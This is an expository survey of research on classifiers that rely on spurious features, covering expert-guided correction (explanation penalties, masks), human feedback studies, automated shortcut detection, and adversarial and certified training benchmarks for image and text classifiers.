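*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) mentions a model meant to help decide which pneumonia patients needed care first. The model had learned that asthma lowers a patient's risk. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but patients with asthma had done better in the hospital data because they had received better care. A record of why each patient got their label wouldn't have exposed the problem, since the labels were real outcomes. Someone who knew about the asthma rule could have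 predicted its effect on the model's answers, but would have had to compare the rule with what doctors know to see that it was dangerous.

Liu and Liu's expert could record a reason for each label, but this doesn't test what the network bases its predictions on. Most of the research has focused on getting networks to base their predictions on the same features an expert would use.

### Marking what should not count

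In explanatory interactive learning, a person corrects the classifier's reasons as well as its answers. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, describe the loop:

1. The program picks an example and the classifier labels it.
2. An explanation method estimates which features drove the answer. For images, the result is usually a heat map, also known as a saliency map.
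3. A person checks the label and the map. If the label is wrong, the person corrects it. If the label is right but the map highlights something irrelevant, the person marks the irrelevant part.
4. The program retrains the classifier with the corrections and picks the next example.

Ordinary labelling would miss a right answer with a wrong reason, because there is no label to correct.

Ross and colleagues supplied the best-known way to train on the marks. Let A be 1 for each feature d that a person has marked as irrelevant in example n, and 0 otherwise. The loss is

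$$L=-\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk}\;+\;\lambda_1\sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log\hat y_{nk}\Big)^2\;+\;\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2$$

where ŷ is the probability that the classifier gives to class k. The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers, and the last keeps the parameters small. The middle term penalises wrong reasons: it grows if a small change to a marked feature would change the classifier's probabilities.

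Suppose the robot's classifier uses two features, x₁ and x₂. x₁ is +1 if the hand is moving towards the arm and −1 if it isn't. x₂ is +1 for a right hand and −1 for a left hand. In the training data, every reach is right-handed and every assembling movement is left-handed, so either feature alone predicts the label perfectly. The classifier computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and converts the total into a probability p of "reaching" with the standard logistic function. An expert marks x₂ as irrelevant, and the derivative in the middle term is w₂(1 − 2p).

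| Weights (w₁, w₂) | p for a right-handed reach | Label loss per example | Penalty per example | p for a left-handed reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 98% | 0.018 | 8.36 | 12% |
| (2, 2) | 98% | 0.018 | 3.72 | 50% |
| (4, 0) | 98% | 0.018 | 0 | 98% |

These three classifiers fit the labels equally well, and the preference for small parameters slightly favours (2, 2). With the penalty, (4, 0) scores much better than the other two, and it is the only one of the three that reliably recognises a left-handed reach.

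Ross and colleagues tested the loss on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. In training, the shade of the square revealed the digit, but in the test it was random. An ordinary network scored 55% on the test. A network trained with the squares marked did as well as one trained on digits without squares, which scored 96%.

The penalty strength, λ₁, is hard to choose because held-out data usually contain the spurious feature too. Ross and colleagues suggest raising λ₁ until the first two terms of the loss are about equally large. Marking a small number of images can be enough. On an artificial task with two equally valid rules, marking about 1,000 images (5% of the data) made the network switch rules, and 50 were enough if every training batch included some of them.

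### Diseased leaves and skin lesions

Schramowski and colleagues applied the loop to a real scientific problem. They cut discs from healthy sugar beet leaves and from leaves infected with a fungus, laid them on a nutrient gel, and recorded them with a camera that captures many wavelengths. A network separated the two groups with 99% accuracy, which was suspicious because only about half of the infected samples had visible spots. Heat maps suggested that the network recognised infected samples by the gel. The gel did reflect light differently under infected leaves, but the network couldn't use that difference to detect infection in a field, where there is no gel.

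A plant biologist decided that the background of an image is never a valid reason for a classification. The researchers turned this decision into a mask for every image and retrained the network with a penalty for relying on the background. Accuracy on ordinary test images fell to 95%, as expected when a useful clue is removed. The researchers also tested the network without this clue by replacing the background of each test image with a uniform average.

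In *Towards Trustable Skin Cancer Diagnosis via Rewriting Model's Decision* (2023), Yan, Yu and colleagues worked with concepts instead of pixels. A program grouped a network's heat maps into clusters, and a person named what the maps in each cluster had in common, such as dark corners, rulers or hairs. For each concept, the researchers collected 70 images with it and 70 without it, and found the direction in the network's internal features that separated the two groups. The classifier then made its predictions from concept scores, so one rule, such as "ignore dark corners", could apply to every image. The researchers built five training sets in which every image of one class had a particular artefact, and test sets in which the artefact no longer indicated the class.

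| Test without the spurious clue | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves, background replaced by the average background | 81% | 87% |
| Leaves, background replaced by the average of whole images | 50% | 82% |
| Skin, dark corners on melanomas in training | 60.9% | 83.2% |
| Skin, hairs on benign lesions in training | 64.3% | 74.9% |
| Skin, dark borders on benign lesions in training | 72.1% | 75.9% |
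| Skin, rulers on benign lesions in training | 77.9% | 80.4% |
| Skin, air pockets on melanomas in training | 60.6% | 62.2% |

Correction helped in every row, but by very different amounts. The gain for the leaves was 6 or 32 points, depending on the colour of the replacement background, so neither number is a good estimate of the gain in a field. The method failed on ordinary colour versions of the same images. Schramowski and colleagues tried penalties from 0.1 to 1,000, but none made the network ignore the background completely, probably because three colour channels carry too little information about the leaf.

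The result for dark corners is the most relevant to safety. The uncorrected network recognised 23% of melanomas, because it had learned to associate dark corners with melanoma, and the corrected one recognised 85%. Accuracy on benign lesions dropped from about 98% to 81%, as calculated from the overall figures and the equal class sizes. The correction is worthwhile if a false alarm means an extra appointment and a miss means an untreated cancer.

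Yan and colleagues think that removing air pockets helped so little because air pockets aren't an important clue. But the network was right only 61% of the time when they no longer revealed the class, so it may well have relied on them. Perhaps the 140 example images didn't capture the concept well enough for the rule to work. Accuracy also depends on how the correction is implemented. With a simple linear layer on top of the concept scores, the dark-corner rule gave 47% accuracy, worse than no correction.

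All five skin datasets were built to contain an extreme spurious feature. In a more natural test, Yan and colleagues told a skin classifier to ignore the concept of dark skin. On a separate dataset, the chance that it ranked a malignant lesion above a benign one rose from 63.4% to 64.6% overall, and from 57.9% to 60.0% for the darkest skin.

### When the test contains the same clue

Many studies' results are hard to interpret because they have no test set without the spurious feature. In *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022), Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues compared six correction methods. On their version of the digits with grey squares, the penalty of Ross and colleagues raised accuracy from 78.9% to 98.8%, the same as without squares. On a real collection of skin lesions, none of the six methods improved accuracy. But Yan and colleagues point out that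 removing a spurious feature may not improve accuracy if the test images also contain it.

In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026) trained a network to classify people in photographs as male or female, and used outlines of the people to simulate a user who marks the background as irrelevant. In the best runs, the share of the heat map that fell on the background dropped from 74% to about 50%. But accuracy was below the original 74.6% in 20 of 22 runs, and the most accurate run beat it by less than a percentage point, or about two of the 257 test images. The networks may have lost a shortcut that also worked on the test images, or the corrections may have made them worse. Testing them on photographs with swapped backgrounds could have shown which explanation was right.

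Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, are more sceptical of the penalty. They trained networks on small sets of images, each with a box around the part that determines its class, and found that the penalty rarely beat training on labels alone. In one task, the networks learned to tell foxes with triangular heads from cats with round heads, and then had to classify bare triangles and circles. With 100 training images, networks trained on labels alone scored 62%, and those with the penalty scored 61%.

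Their explanation is that the label loss and the penalty can pull the parameters in opposite directions. They therefore alternate between training on labels and training an added layer to make the features of the whole image resemble those of the boxed part. This method scored 81%, so the expert's information was evidently useful, but the penalty was a poor way to use it. The result doesn't contradict the work on grey squares, because these training images had no planted shortcut for the penalty to remove. Tao and Shokri recommend deleting known shortcuts from the data, which is simpler when the shortcut can be cropped out, as a grey square can. This wouldn't work for a shortcut such as a patient's history of better care.

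### Satisfying the penalty without changing the reasons

The penalty measures only the effect of tiny changes around the training points. A classifier can barely respond to tiny changes in a feature and still depend on it. In the robot example, the term 3x₂ could be replaced with 3·tanh(20x₂), which rises steeply at zero and is almost perfectly flat at +1 and −1. Every training example would then lie on a flat part, so the penalty would be practically zero, but a left-handed reach would still get a probability of 12%.

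Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, found the same problem in a trained network. Its decision boundary ignored the irrelevant feature near each training point but curved between the points. Forcing the network to be very smooth fixed this, but smoothing can cost accuracy. Their alternative is adversarial training restricted to the marked features:

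$$\min_\theta\sum_n\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x_n),y_n\big)+\alpha\max_{\|\epsilon\|_\infty\le\kappa}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_n+\epsilon\odot m_n),\,y_n\big)\Big]$$

Here m is 1 for irrelevant features and 0 for the rest, so the search can change only the features the expert has marked, and by at most κ. In the robot example, a search with κ = 2 can turn a right-handed reach into a left-handed one. The loss on that altered example is 2.13 instead of 0.018, so training would correct the step that the gradient penalty missed.

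This also offers a way to avoid false adversaries. An expert's marks show which features can change without affecting the label, so the program can keep the same label even after changing those features a lot. Schramowski and colleagues did something similar by adding copies of training images in which they had randomised the marked pixels. On pictures of clothing with misleading corner patches, one such copy per image raised accuracy from 48% to 82%. However, if someone wrongly marks a feature as irrelevant, the classifier learns to ignore it.

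The search gets harder as the number of irrelevant features grows. Heo and colleagues analyse a simple regression in which D irrelevant features each match the answer exactly, and the only relevant feature matches it with a noise variance of 1/K. If training averages over random changes to the irrelevant features, the relevant one gets a weight of K/(K + D), which is only 0.1 when K = 10 and D = 90. In their experiments, combining the search with the gradient penalty worked best and cut the error rate by 20% to 90% compared with the best earlier method.

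### Heat maps that mislead

People can correct only the mistakes that an explanation reveals. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained models to rely on planted spurious features and tested whether three types of explanation would reveal this reliance to a user who didn't know what to look for. The explanations were ineffective, especially for features that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Heat maps sometimes pointed to a spurious feature that the model wasn't using, which could lead an expert to correct a mistake the model wasn't making.

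*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective after all, and evaluates them by comparing explanations of models with and without a spurious feature. This fairly tests whether an explanation contains information about the feature. But an expert normally has only one model and no clean version to compare it with, so the expert could still miss that information. The problem extends beyond heat maps. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes detecting spurious correlations as a significant challenge for interpretability methods, including newer ones that break a network's internal activity into separate features.

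Different explanation methods can also give conflicting results about whether a correction has worked. Friedrich and colleagues scored how strongly each method's map still highlighted the grey squares. After training with the gradient penalty, the gradient-based score fell from 23% to 0%, as expected, because the penalty targets gradients. The score based on LIME, which alters parts of an image and measures how the classifier's answer changes, fell only from 60% to 32%. Accuracy had fully recovered, however, so LIME's map probably overstated the remaining problem. On the real skin lesions, the LIME score barely moved, from 64% to 59%, and there was no test without the spurious feature to show which map was right. Such a test is better evidence than any map. Bender and colleagues avoid heat maps altogether by using counterfactual images.

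Some spurious features can't be marked. *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers* (2026) notes that gradient penalties and related methods need the shortcut to be an explicit input to the model. The robot example above met this condition only because "right or left hand" was an input feature. In the original wrist recordings, the input is sixty coordinates, and handedness is a pattern spread across all of them. An expert who marked the right wrist as irrelevant would remove real evidence of a reach. Concept scores like those of Yan and colleagues might work, but someone would have to record left-handed examples to define the concept, and could then add them to the training data.

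### How good is people's feedback?

The plant, skin and gender studies all used masks or rules that researchers applied consistently to every image. Real users get tired, and a run of good explanations might make them careless. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, tested this in two studies with 713 people. Participants saw heavily blurred photographs, each with a box that supposedly showed where an image classifier had found a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it to the right place. The classifier was fictitious, so the researchers could control when the boxes were wrong.

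In the first study, 359 people each judged 40 images, and 60% of the boxes they were shown were correct. For one group, the share of correct boxes rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second. For another it fell from 80% to 40%, and for a third it stayed at 60%. The order barely affected the quality of the feedback. In all three groups, the boxes that participants drew covered 75% to 76% of the face on average.

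Image difficulty mattered far more, with 88% coverage on easy images and 62% on hard ones. Coverage was also lower when the original box was wrong (69%) than when it was right (80%). Confirming a correct box takes one click and gives a perfect score, so this gap doesn't necessarily mean that people trusted the box too much.

Order had its clearest effect on hard images with wrong boxes. Among people who had seen many errors early on, the final boxes overlapped the wrong one by 19%, compared with 24% in the other two groups, so early errors seem to have made them slightly more sceptical. In the second study, 354 people did two sessions and were told that the classifier had been updated in between. Its accuracy in the first session had no effect on how much they agreed with it in the second, and average coverage was 78% in every group.

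Earlier research was more worrying. According to Pesenti and colleagues, a 2021 study by Nourani and colleagues found that people who saw a system do well at first relied on it too much and made more mistakes, while those who saw early errors underestimated it. Those participants chose which cases to inspect but couldn't correct the system. A 2020 study by Honeycutt and colleagues let participants make corrections and found no effect of order, although giving feedback lowered their trust in the model. Having to act on each explanation may keep people alert, but the studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

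The six-second task is weak evidence about experts. Everyone knows what a face is, so the main obstacles were blur and time pressure. A biologist looking at a leaf has plenty of time, but may not know whether a faint discolouration is a symptom. Experts may also make consistent mistakes regardless of the order of the images, such as judging follicles by size. A more relevant study would show dermatologists real heat maps, with some planted artefacts and some unusual but valid signs of disease, and count how often they mistook one for the other.

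### Trust is not prediction

A classifier that uses better reasons is not necessarily easier for people to predict. Teso and colleagues report that the email sorter with adjustable word weights helped users understand how it worked. This is encouraging, but it may not extend to deep networks. The sorter adds up evidence from words, so its explanation is close to a complete description, while a heat map of a deep network leaves out much more.

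To measure trust, Schramowski and colleagues showed 106 people a simulated classifier whose accuracy rose to 100% over 30 simple images. One group saw no explanations, one saw explanations that settled on the correct rule, and one saw explanations that settled on a wrong one. The wrong explanations lowered trust even though the classifier's answers became perfect. Correct explanations didn't produce significantly more trust overall than no explanations. People evidently care about the classifier's reasons, but the study didn't ask them to predict its answer to a new image.

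Asking users whether they like an explanation can't replace testing whether they can predict the classifier's answers. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) compared useful explanations with empty ones and with none. Users who saw useful explanations and users who saw empty ones were about equally satisfied with the system, and satisfaction had no significant correlation with users' errors. Users' ratings of how well the explanations explained things were more closely related to errors (a correlation of −0.32), but still left most of the variation in performance unexplained. To claim that expert guidance makes a classifier more predictable, researchers would need to have people predict the answers of a guided and an unguided classifier and compare their scores. Neither the leaf study nor the skin study did this.

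### Programs that look for spurious features

If experts struggle to notice unknown shortcuts, a program might do better. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated the whole process for text classifiers:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a small test that a computer can run, such as whether a sentence contains "never".
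2. Statistical checks keep the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data.
3. A language model edits sentences to remove a pattern without changing the correct label. If the classifier's probability for the associated label drops, the classifier was using the pattern.
4. The program retrains the classifier on groups balanced for the confirmed patterns.

The editing step does part of the work a human teacher would otherwise do, and it filters out patterns that are in the data but that the classifier does not use. BERT relied on nine of ten patterns in a collection of sentence pairs, and the stronger RoBERTa relied on six. The most effective retraining method raised BERT's accuracy from about 52% to 65% on a test in which shared words are a misleading clue. People checked 100 of the edits and found that 94 had kept the correct label.

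Ravuru and Srivastava also tested toxic-comment classifiers, which often treat the mere mention of a religion or ethnic group as a sign of toxicity. They measured accuracy on the worst of 16 groups, formed by combining eight identities with the labels "toxic" and "not toxic". BERT scored 59.0% with ordinary training and 71.8% after retraining with the discovered patterns. Earlier work in which people labelled the identities by hand reached 70.1%. The difference between the last two results is within the noise, so the program matched the human labels with much less human effort. Average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%.

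The patterns covered six of the eight identities but missed "male" and "female". With another retraining method, for all eight groups, the patterns made the classifier more accurate on harmless comments but less accurate on toxic ones than simple word statistics did. For a safety classifier, someone has to decide whether fewer false alarms justify missing more toxic comments.

It's also easier to rediscover known shortcuts than to find new ones. Ravuru and Srivastava chose BERT and RoBERTa because earlier researchers had documented their biases. Their program can find only patterns that a short computable test can detect, so it misses shortcuts based on topic, style or meaning. Detecting a classifier's reliance on the nutrient gel would require a different program, and that program would still need a reason to treat the gel as irrelevant. A language model may know enough biology to supply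 that reason, but none of these studies compared a language model with a biologist on the same classifier.

Ross and colleagues proposed dividing the work between a program and an expert. The program trains a classifier, marks the features it relied on most as forbidden, trains another, and repeats. This produces several accurate classifiers that rely on different features, and an expert picks the one whose features make sense. On the digits with grey squares, the second classifier ignored the squares well enough to match the accuracy of a network trained without them. By the last round, the classifiers had started to use the squares again in some cases, so running more rounds did not remove the need for an expert to choose.

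## Benchmark results for fully automated adversarial training

Expert guidance is worth paying for only if it achieves something software can't achieve alone. Most experiments with human labels and explanations compared them with ordinary training, which is fairly easy to beat. Adversarial training with copied labels is harder to beat, and researchers have tested it on public benchmarks for almost a decade.

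### Projected gradient descent and TRADES

For a large network, no formula gives the worst permitted change to an input. Programs therefore approximate the inner maximum of adversarial training with projected gradient descent (PGD). *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* describes common settings for CIFAR-10, whose photographs have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each. The limit ε is 8/255, so each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by at most 8. The attack has four steps:

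1. The program changes every colour value by a random amount within the limit.
2. It calculates whether raising or lowering each value would increase the loss, and moves each value by 2 in that direction.
3. If a value is now more than 8 away from the original, the program clips it back to the limit.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until it has moved the values ten times.

A value of 100 in the original image can therefore end up anywhere from 92 to 108. If it starts at 105 and raising it keeps increasing the loss, it moves to 107 and then to 109, which the program clips to 108. In symbols, with step size α and label y, the change δ after step t is

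$$\delta^{t}=\operatorname{clip}_{\varepsilon}\Big(\delta^{t-1}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}\,L(f_\theta(x+\delta^{t-1}),\,y)\big)\Big)$$

The outer update then adjusts the network's parameters to lower its loss on the altered images. A popular choice of loss for this is TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019 to balance accuracy against robustness:

$$L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)$$

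The first term is the ordinary loss on the original image. The second, the KL divergence, measures how much the network's probabilities on the altered image differ from those on the original. A larger β puts more weight on consistency, and 5 is a typical value.

Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives "cat" a probability of 90% on the original image and 60% on the altered one. The first term is 0.11 and the second is 5 × 0.23, for a total of 1.24. If the network gave "cat" only 70% on the original and still 60% on the altered image, the total would drop to 0.47. This may help explain why robust networks tend to be less confident. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, report that robust networks have 60% to 70% confidence in their correct answers on CIFAR-10, compared with 95% or more for many ordinary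 networks.

TRADES still has the problem of false adversaries, even though its second term doesn't contain the label y. That term uses the network's prediction on the original image in place of the label, so training pushes the network to make the same prediction on the changed image, even when the change alters the correct class.

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation. A forward pass calculates the network's answer. A backward pass calculates how the loss depends on the image or on the parameters. It takes about as much computation as a forward pass for the image, and about twice as much for the parameters.

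| Part of one training step | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training: one forward pass and one backward pass | 3 |
| Adversarial training: answer on the original, for use in the attack | 1 |
| Ten attack steps, each with a forward and a backward pass | 20 |
| Answers on the original and the altered image, for the TRADES loss | 2 |
| Backward pass for both images, to update the parameters | 4 |
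| Adversarial training in total | 27 |

Each step of adversarial training therefore takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Most of the extra computation goes into the attack, so researchers have looked for ways to shorten or avoid it. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, divide the earlier attempts into three groups: reusing calculations from one update in the next, taking a single attack step and repairing the resulting instability, and replacing the attack with a penalty on how sharply the loss changes around each input.

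Johnson and Rim's method finds the sensitive directions from calculations the network already makes during a forward pass. It takes about as much computation as 2.8 attack steps, and training with a 40-step attack takes 8.7 times as much computation as training with their method. The resulting networks were as robust as those from 40-step training against changes of up to 1.2% of the input's length, but less robust against larger ones. Johnson and Rim tested the method only on handwritten digits, so it's unclear whether the saving would carry over to photographs.

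*TASER* (Kozyra and Reinert, 2026) also avoids the attack. Its penalty targets directions in which the density of the training data changes fastest, since these often lead away from realistic inputs. The paper reports gains under distribution shift in several settings. Its tests include recordings of moving skeletons, which are closer to the robot's task than photographs are. The method gives no formal limit on the number of errors.

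### Certified training

Accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on a network's true robustness, because a better attack might succeed where the tested ones failed. Certified training aims for a proof that no permitted change to the input can alter the classifier's answer. One version, which Liu and Liu used as a comparison on their motion data, minimises an upper bound on the loss. Another limits how fast the network's output can change as its input changes.

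*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) takes the second route. Suppose the robot's classifier outputs a number f(x) that is positive for "reaching" and negative for "assembling". If f(x) can never change by more than K times the distance the input moves, then moving the input by less than |f(x)|/K cannot alter the answer. For example, if f(x) is 0.6 and K is 2, the guaranteed distance is 0.3.

It is hard to find a small K for a deep network. Multiplying the layers' limits gives a valid K, but it is often far too large. Ten layers with a limit of 1.5 each give a K of about 58, even if the network as a whole is much less sensitive. Hu and colleagues build their layers from matrices that rotate or reflect their input without stretching it, which keeps K at 1. This let them train networks with one to two billion parameters on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Certified accuracy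 rose by up to 8 points over earlier networks of this type. Randomised smoothing, the main alternative, averages the classifier's answers over many noisy copies of the input, and its guarantee holds only with high probability.

The ImageNet result covers changes that move an image a straight-line distance of at most 1, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. The usual ImageNet attack test allows every value to change by up to 4/255, which can move a standard ImageNet picture a distance of about 6.1, so the certificate doesn't cover all of the changes in that test.

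A certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same. If the robot's hand position is 0.70 and the guaranteed distance is 0.3, the classifier provably answers "reaching" for every position down to 0.40. The worker is still assembling between 0.40 and 0.60, so the certified answer is wrong there.

### Accuracy on image benchmarks

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four strong attacks. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared all 186 of RobustBench's adversarially trained models with ordinary classifiers. The table shows the most robust model on each benchmark.

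| Benchmark | Permitted change | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Accuracy on unaltered images | Best ordinary classifier on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per colour value | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | straight-line distance of 0.5 | 87.3% | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per colour value | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per colour value | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

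These records and the newest models on the leaderboard date from 2024. The record scores are far from perfect, but an ordinary network typically scores close to zero under such attacks.

The last two columns overstate how much adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images, because the best ordinary classifiers often have better architectures than the robust ones. When Bunzel compared only networks with identical architectures, the average drop was 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 limit, 8.5 on ImageNet and 14.0 on CIFAR-100.

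The larger loss on CIFAR-100 fits the explanation that false adversaries cause the trade-off, since more classes look alike when there are 100 of them. A shortage of data could also cause the larger loss, since CIFAR-100 has only a tenth as many training images per class as CIFAR-10. The benchmark doesn't separate these explanations.

### What data and size contribute

The robustness of CIFAR-10 classifiers has improved a great deal without help from experts. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, a 2026 paper on a plug-in defence, reports scores of roughly 48% to 50% under AutoAttack for a mid-sized network. The scaling study behind the PGD settings above reached 73.7% with a much larger network and 500 million training examples, drawn from 300 million generated images, some of them used more than once. The 75.3% record came from the same architecture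 with an extra step after training.

Generated images can even replace the real ones. A network trained only on generated images reached 71.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, slightly better than the previous record. Accuracy depended on the quality of the images and the balance between data and network size. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more data but with the same computing budget as the earlier record holder, scored about a point higher than that network, which had 267 million parameters.

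*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* also fits equations to these training runs and predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Reaching human level would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. Extrapolating this far is risky, but the estimates suggest that further progress needs better methods as well as more computing.

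At this scale, nobody could check every copied label. Judging 500 million altered images at one per second would take a person nearly 16 years without a break. People would have to help by writing rules or by labeling a small, well-chosen sample.

Some models can also use more computation when they answer, for instance by reasoning at length first. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Get Rich or Die Scaling* on models that answer questions about images. The extra computation helped mainly when the model had already gone through adversarial training, so it seems to add to that training rather than replace it.

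### Text classifiers

Text has no natural equivalent of a tiny change to every pixel. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) used attacks that add a short string to the text. The main one, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), starts with ten arbitrary tokens (words or word fragments) and repeatedly swaps one for another that raises the classifier's loss, usually producing a string that looks like gibberish.

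The classifiers came from Pythia, a family of language models trained on the same data. Four of the tasks were to detect spam, to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, to check whether two passwords match, and to judge which of two words is longer. In each round of adversarial training, a program attacked 200 training examples, added them to a pool, and trained the classifier on 1,000 examples, some attacked and some unaltered.

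On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training reduced the share of successful attacks from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Accuracy on unaltered text usually stayed the same or improved, so the trade-off between robustness and accuracy seen in image classifiers is not universal. Learning to ignore a string of gibberish probably does little harm to a classifier's accuracy, because the string is unrelated to the correct answer.

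Howe and colleagues gave each attacked example the same label as the original. For two tasks, they built the examples so that an attack couldn't change the correct answer, and for the others they checked a random sample by hand. Checking only a sample was a sensible use of human time, because adding gibberish to a spam email doesn't make it legitimate. It wouldn't be enough for attacks that reword a text, such as the machine-written paraphrases in the injury project.

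Larger models needed fewer examples to become robust, but more computing, since each example costs more to process. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed the published data for eight model sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, and registered the analysis plan before looking at the outcomes. Canale measured the computing needed to bring the success rate of GCG down to 10% and found that it grows as a power of the number of parameters N:

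| Task | Power of N (95% interval) | Extra computing for a model ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.60 (0.42 to 0.78) | 4.0 times |
| Film reviews | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.54) | 2.2 times |
| Matching passwords | 0.40 (0.24 to 0.55) | 2.5 times |
| Word length | 0.49 (0.19 to 0.78) | 3.1 times |

The compute needed for the original training grows in proportion to model size (N), so adversarial training adds a smaller share as models grow. For spam, that share fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

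The true powers may be higher, though, because differences in the training schedule probably inflated the small models' costs. The smallest models went through 60 rounds and the largest through 5, and attacks grew stronger more slowly for the small ones. Among the four smallest sizes, which all had the same schedule, the estimate for spam was 0.25, but its interval, from −0.37 to 0.87, is too wide for the estimate to be very informative.

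The target also holds the attacker's strength fixed. Howe and colleagues let both sides use more compute and found that attackers had the advantage at every model size. When the defender doubled the compute used for adversarial training, the attacker needed less than double its own compute to keep the same success rate. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, so it might eventually disappear, but their data don't reach that point.

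### Attacks that nobody trained against

A high benchmark score means that a classifier resists a particular kind of change. Howe and colleagues found that training against GCG also protected classifiers against BEAST, a weaker attack that builds its string one token at a time. When the attack string came just before the end of the text instead of at the very end, large models kept most of their robustness and small ones kept less. When it came at the beginning, no model of any size resisted reliably.

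Adversarial training also requires a strong enough attack. In Canale's reanalysis, no classifier trained against random strings reached the 10% target against GCG, at any size or on any of the four tasks.

Image classifiers have similar gaps. Most models on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard were trained against attacks that limit the change to each colour value, but an attacker can use a different distance measure. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from the leaderboard under several distance measures and reports an average worst-case gap of 23.5 points.

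Many image changes that matter in practice fall outside any small ε-ball. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel et al., 2025) tested 36 image classifiers on pictures with overlaid coloured patterns, added objects, blur and other damage, and on artistic versions of the same subjects. On average, attacks succeeded about 3 percentage points less often against models with ten times more training data, and about 13 points less often against models with ten times more parameters. These figures overlap because the larger models also tended to have more data. The most robust model was trained on a carefully selected dataset and slightly outperformed models trained on about 155 times more data.

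Zimmerli and colleagues then trained three networks on images with such patterns, and the networks became robust to new shapes but not to new colours. Anyone could have told the developers that the colour of the pattern is irrelevant, and a program could then have varied it at random. The developers couldn't learn this from the search for adversarial examples because nobody had included other colours in it.

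### Whether people still recognise the correct class

Copied labels are harmless if people still see the original class after an attack, and several studies suggest that they usually do. Six people who classified the images with coloured patterns were right more than 93% of the time at every level of difficulty. In *Assessing Robustness via Score-Based Adversarial Image Generation* (2023), a generative model altered 50 photographs without staying inside a small ε-ball, and a majority of human judges still chose the correct class for 94% of them. The figure was only 70% for images that the model generated from scratch to fool a classifier. Those images had no original photograph to copy a label from, so each was labelled with the class it was intended to show.

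In the CIFAR-10 scaling study, three people judged the attacked images that had fooled the network. They were right about 64% of the time on average, some 25 points less often than on the same images before the attack. If people classified all the other attacked images correctly, their overall accuracy would be about 90%, close to the level where the equations predict that networks will stop improving. Three judges are too few for a precise estimate, but they saw the images at the same small size both times, so the 25-point drop shows that the attack itself made many of them harder to recognise.

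These results conflict less than they seem to. An attacker can usually fool an ordinary network by adding what looks like faint noise, but often has to change what the picture shows to fool a robust one. McDonald and colleagues asked several models for the shape of a football and used an attack to make them answer "cube". The successful attack on an ordinary model added noise and left the ball round, while the one on the most robust model turned the ball into something like a cube. As automated training improves, more of the remaining answers counted as errors may be correct descriptions of a changed image. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) found the reverse problem on digits, where a model keeps its original answer even though the digit has changed.

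Supporters of automation can reply that small changes to photographs still rarely alter the correct class, so an expert would add little. The benchmark results largely support this argument. Larger networks and more data raised accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 by about 25 points, while removing every test image with a doubtful label raised the best network's score by about 6. Wrong labels could do more damage in training than in testing. The scaling study found signs that attacks used in training also create unrecognisable images, but it doesn't measure the harm these images do.

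Salvatore and colleagues give another reason to doubt that labelling more images would help. They generated images that ordinary networks confidently place in a class such as "cat". Most of these look like noise to a person, and they vary in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while real photographs of a class vary in about 20. The most robust networks do better but still accept so many meaningless images that an expert could reject them one at a time for years and hardly reduce their number.

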